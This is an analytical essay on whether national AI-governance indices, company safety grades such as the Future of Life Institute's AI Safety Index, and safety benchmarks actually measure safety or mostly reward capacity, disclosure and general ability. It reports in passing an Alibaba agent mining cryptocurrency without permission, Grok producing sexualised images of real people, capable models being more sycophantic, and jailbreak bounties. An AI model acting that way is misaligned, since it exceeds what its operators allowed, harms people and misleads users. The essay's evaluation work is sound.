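Adams and colleagues report evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a country had an active framework on a topic, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. This is probably the index's most useful finding, because it separates governments that have only published a framework from those that have followed it up. It doesn't show that the follow-up worked. Adeleke and colleagues state that the index does not directly assess whether governance measures are effective and does not measure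 the real-world impacts of AI systems.

Policy scores can also rise together for reasons other than wealth. For EU countries, the index accepted the AI Act and two other EU regulations as binding frameworks on ten of its 17 policy indicators. The AI Act alone accounts for 51 of the 76 new enforceable protections that the index has recorded since its first edition. These laws may protect people well, but a high score on all ten indicators reflects a few EU laws, so it is not ten separate pieces of evidence about a national government.

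Wealth does not fully determine a country's rank in the index. Nigeria finished one place above New Zealand, with 45.9 to 45.8. New Zealand had about twice Nigeria's score for enabling conditions, but Nigeria scored 51.2 for policy and New Zealand scored 29.9. A poor country can make up for weak institutions in the index by adopting AI policies, though these do not necessarily make its people safer.

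### The penalty for misuse

Adeleke and colleagues reduce the raw score for governments that have used AI in unacceptable ways. Researchers looked for credible evidence in seven categories, including mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, discriminatory public services and the use of AI in armed conflict. They found it in 35 of the 135 countries.

| Documented cases | Raw score multiplied by | Final score if the raw score is 70 |
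|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 70.0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 67.2 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 65.1 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 63.7 |
| 4 or more | 0.90 | 63.0 |

A country with a raw score of 70 and four documented cases therefore ends up with 63, still far above the world average of about 35. The penalty never exceeds 10%, however many cases researchers find. Each category counts once regardless of severity, so a nationwide surveillance network lowers a country's score no more than a single small one. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well.

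Adeleke and colleagues intend the penalty to prevent strong performance elsewhere from fully offsetting misuse, but it may not do so for an average country. Suppose a country has a raw score of 35 and no framework on labour protections. It then publishes a broad guideline on them that covers every theme the index assesses and applies to both government and business. The guideline earns 9 of the 22 points for that indicator, which adds 1.6 to the country's raw score. If researchers also document the government's first unacceptable use of AI that year, such as scanning faces in public squares, the final score is 36.6 × 0.96, or about 35.2, which is still slightly higher than before.

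The penalty also depends on what researchers can find. The Netherlands had the highest raw score, 77.2, but fell to fifth place after receiving the full 10% penalty. China received the same percentage penalty, while Turkmenistan received none. The Dutch government keeps a public register of its algorithms, and Adams and colleagues accept that more transparent countries may suffer from detection bias. They argue that the variety of countries on the list shows such evidence can be collected. That is a fair reason to keep the indicator, but a clean record does not prove good conduct.

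Despite these faults, this is the only part of the index that directly addresses harmful uses of AI. Without it, the Netherlands would have ranked first.

### How a statistical audit can disfavour risk indicators

The auditors of the Global Index on Responsible AI, like those at the Joint Research Centre, want indicators to be "mostly positively – but not strongly – correlated". They also suggest a minimum correlation of 0.30, and they consider correlations above 0.92 too strong. Adeleke and colleagues call the audit independent. Adams and colleagues thank one of Adeleke's co-authors, Daniela Benavente, for the index's statistical review.

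The audit found two low correlations, one between the rule of law and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources (0.14) and one between public service delivery and civil society's ability to hold government to account (0.23). The first isn't surprising, since a poor country with large hydroelectric dams can have cleaner power than a rich one that burns gas.

Low-carbon electricity, which the makers kept in the index, is also the indicator whose removal would change the rankings most, with combined shifts of 34 places. This is partly because it has a fairly high weight, but also because it contains information that the other indicators don't.

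An indicator of actual harm could easily fail the same test. An index might have ten indicators of institutions, skills and infrastructure that all correlate with one another at 0.5, and an eleventh, freedom from serious AI incidents, that is uncorrelated with them. With equal weights, each of the first ten correlates with the total at 0.73, while freedom from incidents correlates at only 0.13. An auditor would report that the eleventh indicator hardly contributes to the index.

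If rich countries use more AI and therefore have more incidents, freedom from incidents could correlate negatively with the other indicators. Suppose its correlation with each of them is −0.3. Its correlation with the total score is then −0.28, so countries with higher scores tend to have more incidents, even though the index awards points for having fewer. Deleting the incident indicator would make the index more coherent, but it would also remove the only evidence of a problem with the index.

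The test is useful because a low correlation can reveal bad data or an indicator scored backwards. It suits an index of one underlying quality, such as administrative capacity. But safety depends on hazard and exposure as well as safeguards, and these needn't rise and fall together. Index makers can avoid the problem by publishing harm as a separate score next to capacity, or by applying it outside the average, as with the penalty for misuse.

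### The AGILE Index

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rates 40 countries on 43 indicators. It starts from the principle that a country's level of governance should match its level of AI development, so one of its four pillars is AI development itself, including papers, patents, data centres, supercomputers and private investment.

The total is the average of the four pillars, so it doesn't show whether governance and development match. A country that scores 80 for development and 20 for governance has the same average as one that scores 50 for each. Zeng and colleagues examine the match separately, and class Ireland, Israel and New Zealand as "governance shortfallers" because their AI industries have outpaced their rules. The overall ranking still gives such countries full credit for their industries.

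Incidents affect the score through a dimension called "AI risk exposure". The makers put the number of recorded incidents and the number relative to GDP on a common scale, average them and subtract the result from 100, so fewer incidents mean a higher score. This dimension makes up half of one pillar, and so one-eighth of the overall score.

Dividing incidents by GDP introduces wealth into the measure of harm. If two countries have equal populations and 100 recorded incidents each, but one has a GDP of $4 trillion and the other $1 trillion, the first has 25 incidents per trillion dollars and the second has 100. The richer country looks four times as safe on this half of the measure, although its people experienced just as many incidents.

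The total score generally rises with GDP per head, though Zeng and colleagues point out exceptions in both directions. They suggest that economic development often supports stronger AI governance. Their averages for richer and poorer countries show where the difference comes from:

| Pillar | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI development | 48 | 24 |
| Governance environment | 71 | 72 |
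| Governance instruments | 58 | 38 |
| Governance effectiveness | 43 | 46 |
| Average of the four | 55 | 45 |

The AI development pillar contributes six points of the ten-point gap. Without it, the gap would shrink to about five points, all from governance instruments such as laws, standards and official bodies. Middle-income countries score slightly higher on the two pillars that include incidents and effectiveness. The averages support the claim that rich countries have more AI and more rules for it, but not the claim that their rules work better.

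"Effectiveness" also has an unusual meaning here, because it includes the public's trust in AI, its optimism about AI, and companies' willingness to adopt it. Awareness, trust and optimism all tend to fall as GDP per head rises, and people in Sweden, the United States and France are more cautious than people in China or Indonesia. A sceptical public therefore lowers a country's score, even if the scepticism is well founded and leads companies to be more careful. Including adoption also rewards countries for greater exposure.

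A country's rank can also change when its policy changes, before anyone knows the policy's effect. The United States fell from first place to second, behind China. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to a more lenient approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of President Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. The drop in rank isn't evidence that the repeal made Americans less safe, though it may have.

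### The Global Index for AI Safety

The same research group, led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) a few months before the 2025 AGILE report. It also covers 40 countries. The United States scores highest (76.0), followed by the United Kingdom (74.6) and China (72.7), and Peru scores lowest (15.8).

Incidents and cybersecurity share one of the six pillars, so incidents have a weight of about 8% if the pillars count equally. Safety papers and patents make up another whole pillar, so they would have twice the weight of incidents.

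China and the United States wrote 57% of the safety papers from the 40 countries (28.8% and 28.1% respectively). According to Zeng and colleagues, they also account for about 60% of all AI papers, active AI researchers and large AI systems, so their output of safety research is roughly in proportion to the size of their AI sectors. Safety research makes up the largest share of a country's own AI papers in Singapore (9.1%), Saudi Arabia (8.3%) and the United Arab Emirates (7.7%). This share is a better measure of researchers' focus on safety, because a country cannot raise it just by doing more AI research of every kind.

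Neither figure measures how safe the country is. A paper published in Beijing can help a developer in Lima as much as a developer in Beijing, but the index credits China. The index identifies papers and patents by keywords. A patent on a safety method may discourage other developers from using it. Safety research can reduce risk, but to find out whether it has, an analyst would need to know whether developers used the results and whether their systems then behaved better.

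The index scores institutions as a separate pillar, and the eight highest-ranked countries all have a national AI safety institute or something similar. Argentina is the ninth country credited with an institution, for its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security. The index's source for this unit is an Argentine government page about new tools against cybercrime, so the unit may exist to use AI against criminals rather than to make AI safer. The makers also note that most of the laws they count as AI safety laws focus mainly on cybersecurity and information security. Cybersecurity therefore earns points through both the ITU's index and legislation.

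The existential safety pillar is the clearest example of capacity earning credit for safety. It covers plans to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The makers found no adequate plan in any government. For industry, they used the Future of Life Institute's 2024 grades for companies' existential safety strategies, which ranged from D+ for Anthropic to F for Meta, x.AI and China's Zhipu AI. Only the United States, the United Kingdom and China had a graded company. If the other 37 countries score zero, a country that hosts a developer with a poor safety plan scores higher than one with no such developer, and so no such hazard of its own.

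The index makers conclude that "developed countries are generally better-prepared in addressing AI safety challenges". They attribute this to stronger research, more complete governance frameworks and more international involvement. The index awards points for all three, so the explanation largely repeats the scoring rules. It would be circular to cite the finding as evidence that development makes AI safer.

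The scores only partly support the conclusion. Argentina, India and Brazil rank above Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark, and Belgium is second to last. A large AI sector, a safety institute and participation in international summits seem to matter more than general wealth.

### How far the indices agree

These indices rank countries quite differently. A paper from the Inter-American Development Bank compared seven indices and found average correlations of only 33% to 47%, which means that two indices have about 11% to 22% of their variation in common. The correlations would be much higher if the indices shared a strong common factor, such as national wealth.

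A country's rank can differ widely between indices. The United States is first in both the Oxford Insights index and the Global Index for AI Safety, second in AGILE and 27th in the Global Index on Responsible AI. China is first in AGILE and 42nd in the Global Index on Responsible AI. Norway is first in the Global Index on Responsible AI and 28th of 40 in the Global Index for AI Safety. Across the 35 countries that both of these indices cover, the rank correlation between their scores is 0.02.

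Low agreement between indices limits the charge of circularity. An index of AI policy and an index of AI research can both reward capacity without rewarding the same kind, so critics need to show what each one counts. But low agreement doesn't make either index a measure of safety. Rankings by number of patents and by number of laws might disagree completely, and neither would measure how many people AI had harmed.

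Correlations are also lower when the countries compared are similar. The 35 countries that appear in both indices are mostly rich or large economies, so the comparison leaves out differences in wealth as large as that between Norway and Chad. If it covered all the world's countries, those differences would probably make the two indices agree more.

Some of the disagreement comes from choices within each index. Adeleke and colleagues tested how much their ranking depended on choices such as weights and scales. Under the simpler alternatives, about a third of countries could move by more than ten places. China, ranked 42nd, could have placed anywhere from 40th to 72nd.

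A country's rank can depend as much on the information available about it as on the index's method. China rose from 23rd to 8th in the Oxford Insights index in one year, during which the index also adopted a new framework. Iida and colleagues say the rise reflects a growing evidence base. They believe the index still ranks China too low because its government discloses little about its AI projects.

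These disagreements can carry over into new frameworks for assessing countries, which keep appearing. One, a frontier governance readiness assessment, appeared in November 2026. Another, the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, is meant to assess how well a society could cope with harm from AI, and its Australian trial relied partly on Australia's rankings in other indices. The result of a similar trial for Norway could depend heavily on whether the assessors chose the index that ranks it first or the one that ranks it 28th.

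The Inter-American Development Bank paper also raises the concern that countries may "invest for the index", doing whatever raises their score. Levy Yeyati (2025) argues that existing readiness indexes reward formal strategies and patents but overlook practical uses of AI, informal economies and governments' ability to adapt, which puts Latin America and the Caribbean at a particular disadvantage. A government with a small budget can publish a strategy within months and improve its ranking. Training inspectors to examine a hospital's AI system takes longer and, in most of these indices, would earn little or no more credit.

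## Do safety grades for AI companies reward resources and disclosure?

Safety grades for AI companies reward resources and disclosure, though less mechanically than most national indices do. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, most of the 37 indicators concern what a company has set up, published or promised, and only one records harm. But the grades don't simply follow a company's size or the power of its models. The highest grade is a C+, so the index doesn't support the claim that any company it grades is safe.

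### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the Summer 2026 edition in July. The institute says the index assesses "how responsibly" leading companies develop and deploy AI. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, test results, news reports and a survey of the companies. They sorted it under the 37 indicators, which fall into six domains, and gave it to seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance.

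The reviewers graded nine companies in the domains they knew best, on a scale from A+ (4.3) to F (0). The indicators had no fixed weights, so a reviewer could base a domain's grade on just one of them. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six results to get the overall score. Each domain therefore counts for one-sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten.

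| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
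| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

(The institute's text calls OpenAI's result a C+, but its table says C, which fits a score just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.)

The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't check how far the reviewers agreed, or whether a halo effect influenced the grades.

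The Future of Life Institute uses looser wording for the public than in its description of the method. On its website, it announces that Mistral "scored dead last on safety". A reader could easily take this to mean that Mistral's models do the most harm, but much of the score reflects documents that Mistral hasn't published and programmes that it doesn't run.

### What the 37 indicators count

One way to sort the indicators is by what a company would have to do to improve its result on each. The last column of the table shows how much each category would contribute to the overall score if reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally.

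| Category | What a company would have to do | Indicators | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity or process | Set up or run something, such as a testing programme, a research team or a safeguard | 16 | 48% |
| Disclosure | Publish or report information | 8 | 17% |
| Commitment | Sign a pledge or publish a plan for its future conduct | 8 | 26% |
| Model test | Get better results on a benchmark | 4 | 7% |
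| Outcome | Have less recorded harm, or respond to it better | 1 | 2% |

The disclosure indicators cover:

- methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities
- the whistleblowing policy
- system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its model
- specifications of how the model should behave
- reports to the G7 group of countries
- the institute's own survey
- reporting of serious incidents
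- leaders' public statements about extreme risks.

The commitment indicators are the four parts of a company's safety framework, its strategy for existential safety, and three documents it can sign: the EU's code of practice, the pledges from the 2024 Seoul summit, and a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The model tests are four collections of benchmarks, and the outcome indicator covers major safety incidents. The other 16 indicators count as capacity or process.

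Some of these classifications are debatable. Two indicators counted as capacity or process, military use of AI and the treatment of whistleblowers, cover a company's conduct as well as its policies. Counting both as outcomes would raise the outcome share from 2% to 8%. However, eWeek points out that the reviewers' concern about military contracts is not evidence that military use by itself makes a model unsafe.

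The capacity or process category is also broad, and includes safeguards that act directly on a hazard, such as keeping a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from people who would remove its protections. Such a safeguard can reduce risk more than a new committee would. But in most cases the evidence shows only that a company has a programme or safeguard, not how well it works.

### Where resources earn points

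Uplift trials are experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. One group might plan the steps for making a virus with the model's help, while another uses only the internet. These trials are among the best ways to measure a hazard, but they need volunteers, specialists and sometimes a laboratory, so large companies can afford them more easily than small ones.

This indicator barely separated the companies. The Future of Life Institute found no uplift trial by any of the nine companies for the flagship model it assessed. Anthropic had run trials on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had helped fund a randomised laboratory trial of models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

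The indicator measures whether a company ran a rigorous trial and published it. A company that found its model greatly helped would-be poisoners could earn credit for the experiment, while one with a harmless model and no trial would earn none. Encouraging companies to look for dangers is sensible, but a grade for doing so doesn't measure how safe they are.

The grading scale blurs that difference. For risk assessment, the institute told reviewers that an A means comprehensive evaluations and "no serious harm potential", while an F means no credible assessment and uncontrolled serious harm. No grade fits a company that tests thoroughly and finds a serious danger it can't control, or one that tests nothing and sells a harmless product. The scale has a link between better testing and less harm built into it, and someone might later cite the grades as proof of that link.

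Bug bounties are payments to outsiders who find flaws. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first such jailbreak of GPT-5.5's protections against biological misuse. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products and Meta up to $30,000, although according to the institute's evidence, Meta's scheme covers only privacy and security. xAI's scheme excludes the behaviour of its models. The other four companies have no public programme.

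These sums are small for an AI developer, so the indicator mostly reflects a company's choice to run a programme rather than its wealth, though the company also needs engineers to check the reports and fix the faults. An outcome measure would track how many jailbreaks outsiders found and how long the fixes took, but the institute found no stated repair time for either Anthropic's programme or OpenAI's.

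The grades most clearly reward capacity in existential safety, the domain about controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy". According to the institute, these three scored above the rest only because they had done more research in related fields and given more support to outside researchers. OpenAI, for example, committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent research on misaligned AI. That research might make every company's models safer, but the donation doesn't show that OpenAI can control its own.

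If the three companies had received zero for existential safety, their overall scores would have fallen by roughly 0.2, but their order would have stayed the same. So this credit mainly affects the size of their lead over the other companies.

Having safety staff can also raise a company's grade. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all signed the same Chinese industry commitments, and none has its own safety framework. For safety frameworks, DeepSeek received an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-. The institute explains that reviewers raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly because they have dedicated safety teams. A safety team probably helps, but it is not a framework, and nobody measured what the teams had achieved.

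### Points for disclosure and promises

The institute relies mainly on public information, and it acknowledges that this makes poor transparency hard to tell apart from poor practice. It can't independently verify what companies say, so it has to assume their official reports are truthful. The index also leaves out some important safeguards because too little about them is public. For instance, it doesn't grade spending on protecting model weights from theft, which companies rarely disclose.

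Two companies with the same safeguards can therefore receive different grades if only one describes them publicly. Reviewers faced this problem when they graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which all received an F. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

There are good reasons to reward disclosure. Outsiders can check a published claim, and employees can hold their employer to it. A company that withholds its test results may also be concealing a problem. Disclosure helps people assess a risk, but it doesn't by itself reduce that risk. A company could improve its grade by publishing its system prompt without changing how its model behaves.

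The institute also gives credit for answering its own survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, and these are also the five highest-ranked companies. If ranks had nothing to do with replying, the chance that the five respondents would fill the top five places would be 1 in 126. That makes coincidence unlikely, but there are several possible explanations:

- The credit itself is small. With equal weights in the information sharing domain, going from an F to an A on this indicator would add about 0.07 to the overall score. Even so, Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud, which didn't reply, by only 0.01.
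- The answers supplied evidence for other indicators. Z.ai has published no plan for monitoring its models in internal use, but it told the institute that it logs that use and checks it for abnormal activity.
- Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it.

xAI didn't return the survey, for the first time since the index began, and fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers gave other reasons for its low grades, including large gaps in its testing.

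Promises can count for more than disclosure because they make up all of the safety frameworks domain. The Future of Life Institute reported in the previous edition that reviewers saw a "persistent gap" between published frameworks and what companies actually do. The 2026 edition calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for practice. If that is right, about a quarter of the score, with equal weights, comes from a type of evidence that the institute distrusts.

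Reviewers did take broken or weakened promises into account. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The 2026 version makes a delay depend partly on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the highest grade in the domain, a B-, because its framework was the most detailed. A detailed framework is easier to enforce, but only while the company keeps its terms in place.

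### The Current Harms domain

According to the Future of Life Institute, the Current Harms domain covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Four of its nine indicators are benchmark results, which show how a model behaves in a test, provided the benchmarks are valid. Three are safeguards: protection against harmful modification of the model, watermarks on AI-generated content, and user privacy. The other two, military use and major safety incidents, are new in 2026.

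The incident indicator is therefore the index's only direct measure of harm. It covers publicly known incidents of serious actual or potential harm, but it also grades the company's response, so it again mixes outcomes with disclosure. Alibaba researchers reported that one of their AI agents had started mining cryptocurrency without permission, and reviewers gave the company credit for handling the problem properly. Rewarding openness gives companies a reason to report failures, but it makes the grade a less clear measure of how much harm occurred.

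The institute quotes a reviewer who called this domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and it accepts that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the true amount of harm. Effects such as dependence on chatbots are hard to count or to attribute to one company.

Reviewers nevertheless seem to have given real harm more weight than one indicator in nine. Google DeepMind and xAI had similar test results:

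| Measure | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Center for AI Safety benchmarks (lower is better) | 57.7 | 47.1 |
| Grade for current harms | C | F |

xAI's model matched or beat Google's on all four averages, yet it received a far worse grade. The main reason the reviewers gave was that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of real people, including minors, on a large scale. Google's stronger watermarking may also have contributed to the difference. Meta's D- can't reflect benchmarks at all, because the institute had no results for its model on any of the four.

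So a company with good benchmark results can still fail this domain. But the domain is only one-sixth of the overall score, so good grades elsewhere can make up for a bad one here. A zero for current harms would mean widespread failures and uncontrolled serious harms. If reviewers had given Anthropic that grade, its overall score would have been about 2.2, still higher than Google DeepMind's.

### Do the grades follow capability?

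The companies at the top of the index also build some of the most capable models. Anthropic, which has the highest grade, had the strongest model at the time, according to the institute's evidence. That model, Claude Mythos, had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. DeepSeek, which had no model among the top ten when the institute chose the companies, came eighth.

A leading developer could earn higher grades because it has more researchers to write safety papers, more staff to answer surveys and more reason to test for dangerous abilities. The index has no matching deduction for building a more dangerous model or for having more users. A company whose weak model poses little danger has less need for a plan to control superintelligence, but it still gets an F without one.

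Several results are evidence against a simple link between resources and grades. Meta and Alibaba employ far more people than Anthropic, yet rank fourth and sixth. xAI, a well-funded developer of advanced models, ranks seventh. Google DeepMind, which belongs to one of the world's largest companies, ranks behind two much younger firms.

Changes in the grades over time are mixed. The Future of Life Institute describes the first half of 2026 as a turning point in what AI could do. During that period the overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell and only Meta's rose, which is not what an index that simply tracked capability would show. Over a full year, however, six of the seven companies graded in both editions improved on their July 2025 scores. Anthropic rose only from 2.64 to 2.66, while Google DeepMind rose from 1.76 to 2.01 and xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. The institute changed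 some indicators and reviewers during the year, so small changes in score mean little.

Another check is to compare each company's Current Harms grade with its average grade in the other five domains. The rank correlation is about 0.73, using letter grades in place of the unpublished domain scores. Companies with better processes and documents therefore tended to do better on current harms too, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud beat Meta on current harms despite being well behind it in the other domains.

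This is some evidence that good practice and less harm go together. However, the same panel graded both, and Current Harms itself includes safeguards and policies. With only nine companies, the result is also consistent with a true correlation anywhere between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. A ranking of the same nine companies by capability would have the same weakness. The institute also picks companies mainly for being at or near the frontier, which leaves out the less capable developers that would make the comparison more informative.

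Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance cover many more firms than AI safety grades do. Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel (2020), in *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score*, found that larger companies and those with more resources for supplying ESG data tended to receive higher scores from the data provider Thomson Reuters. Large firms may behave better, or they may simply employ more people to write sustainability reports. The same doubt applies to AI safety grades, particularly where they depend on documents and surveys.

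The index's low grades limit the damage from circular reasoning. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, and reviewers thought none of the leaders had a credible plan for controlling the systems they were building. Anyone arguing that capable companies are low-risk can't honestly cite these results as support. The ranking is easier to misuse, because a company can advertise that it came first. One reviewer warned of companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

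### Other scorecards and shared evidence

SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, also publishes a company scorecard. It rates "risk management practices", according to its statement of purpose, reproduced in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* It relies mainly on what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a detailed assessment by SaferAI staff, applied 65 weighted criteria to 12 companies' frameworks. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible. The paper assesses what the frameworks commit companies to do, not whether the companies do it.

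In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few firm commitments. A company can therefore do useful safety work and get little credit for it from SaferAI. SaferAI updated the ratings again in July 2026.

SaferAI and the AI Safety Index share evidence, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources. For the index's safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own reviewers decide the grades. If those reviewers agreed with SaferAI about every framework, and the index's six domains were unrelated to one another and varied equally, the overall scores would correlate with SaferAI's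 at about 0.41 (1 divided by the square root of 6), because the shared domain is one-sixth of the total.

The institute also borrows from AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that scores companies on how they prepare for extreme risks. The institute uses the website's list of published safety research as evidence for one of the four indicators of existential safety, and adds more recent work and research by companies that the list doesn't cover.

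Graders can reach different verdicts from the same evidence. On the planning section of AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI zero, but the institute's reviewers graded OpenAI slightly above Google DeepMind for existential safety. For sharing information about risks, Stein-Perlman gave xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%, whereas the institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind well ahead on information sharing. The categories and dates differ, but the comparison suggests that grades depend on judgement as well as evidence.

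The Global Index for AI Safety used the institute's 2024 grades, and Yi Zeng, who led the index, is one of the seven reviewers for the institute's 2026 edition. This overlap is unsurprising in a small field and doesn't imply misconduct. But if the national index and the company grades both favour a country's AI industry, those findings aren't independent.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) openly rewards disclosure, which is what it sets out to measure. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators covering matters such as training data, the model itself and how people use it. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* awards Anthropic a point for naming its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, and explaining how website owners can opt out. The point is for the explanation, including whether the company respects opt-outs, so a company that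 openly ignored them could apparently earn it too.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Some of the fall reflects stricter criteria. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for Anthropic, Mistral and four other companies.

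The differences between these results and the AI Safety Index help to separate transparency from the other things that safety grades reward. OpenAI is second in the AI Safety Index but is now in the bottom two of the six companies that Stanford CRFM has scored in every edition of the transparency index. IBM, which the AI Safety Index doesn't cover, has the highest transparency score at 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney share the lowest at 14.

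Resources don't explain this pattern well, since Meta and Alibaba are both in the bottom half. A company's customers seem to matter more. On questions about how they built their models, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points, on average, as the other nine. Business customers may insist on knowing where training data came from before they sign a contract. Their suppliers would then publish more, whether or not the models cause less harm.

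## Do safety benchmarks measure safety or general ability?

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability, some measure something else, and on a few, more capable models score worse. A benchmark's name is a poor guide to which kind it is. The difference matters for any scorecard that uses benchmarks, including the company grades, because a developer might raise its safety scores just by training a larger model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how many benchmarks let developers present capability gains as safety progress, the practice its title refers to.

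### How the Safetywashing study worked

Ren and colleagues first needed a single number for each model's capability. They calculated it for 26 chat models in three steps:

1. They made a table of results on 12 tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Each row was a model and each column a test.
2. They standardised each column, so that a test with widely spread results didn't count for more than the others.
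3. They found the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model, for weights of a fixed overall size.

The weighted sum is the model's capability score:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's standardised result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. Meta's Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. This single sum captured about 71% of the variation in the results, which it could not have done if the 12 tests had little in common.

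Ren and colleagues then ran the safety benchmarks on the same models. They reversed some scores so that a higher number always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between each benchmark and the capability score. For comparison, they noted that the math sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at about 0.82. The tests of ability correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.40 a low correlation.

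### Which benchmarks tracked capability

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
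| Three jailbreak tests | It resists attempts to get around its safety training | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful choices in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | It lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. ETHICS scores also correlated at 0.82 with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore expect a better ETHICS score from a bigger training run, even if nobody at the company had worked on ethics.

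QuALITY tests reading comprehension, but it is listed among safety benchmarks because researchers use it to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks that its supervisors can't fully check. Such experiments may be useful for safety, but a QuALITY score mainly measures how well a model reads.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the difference between knowledge and behaviour may explain some of the results. A model needs knowledge to recognise that an action is wrong, and more capable models have more of it. Sycophancy is a behavioural tendency, and the more capable models were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues caution against relying on this distinction without measuring how a benchmark's scores correlate with general ability, because plausible arguments about what a benchmark tests had often turned out to be wrong.

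Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation and ask the model to choose a response. In one item from TrustLLM, a benchmark collection included in the AI Safety Index, the model is a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. A capable model can easily tell which answer the testers want. An AI agent at work would have to notice the danger in long, untidy inputs, and would have tools it could act with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also count ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI among these questionnaires. They say the evidence that answers fail to predict agents' behaviour is preliminary.

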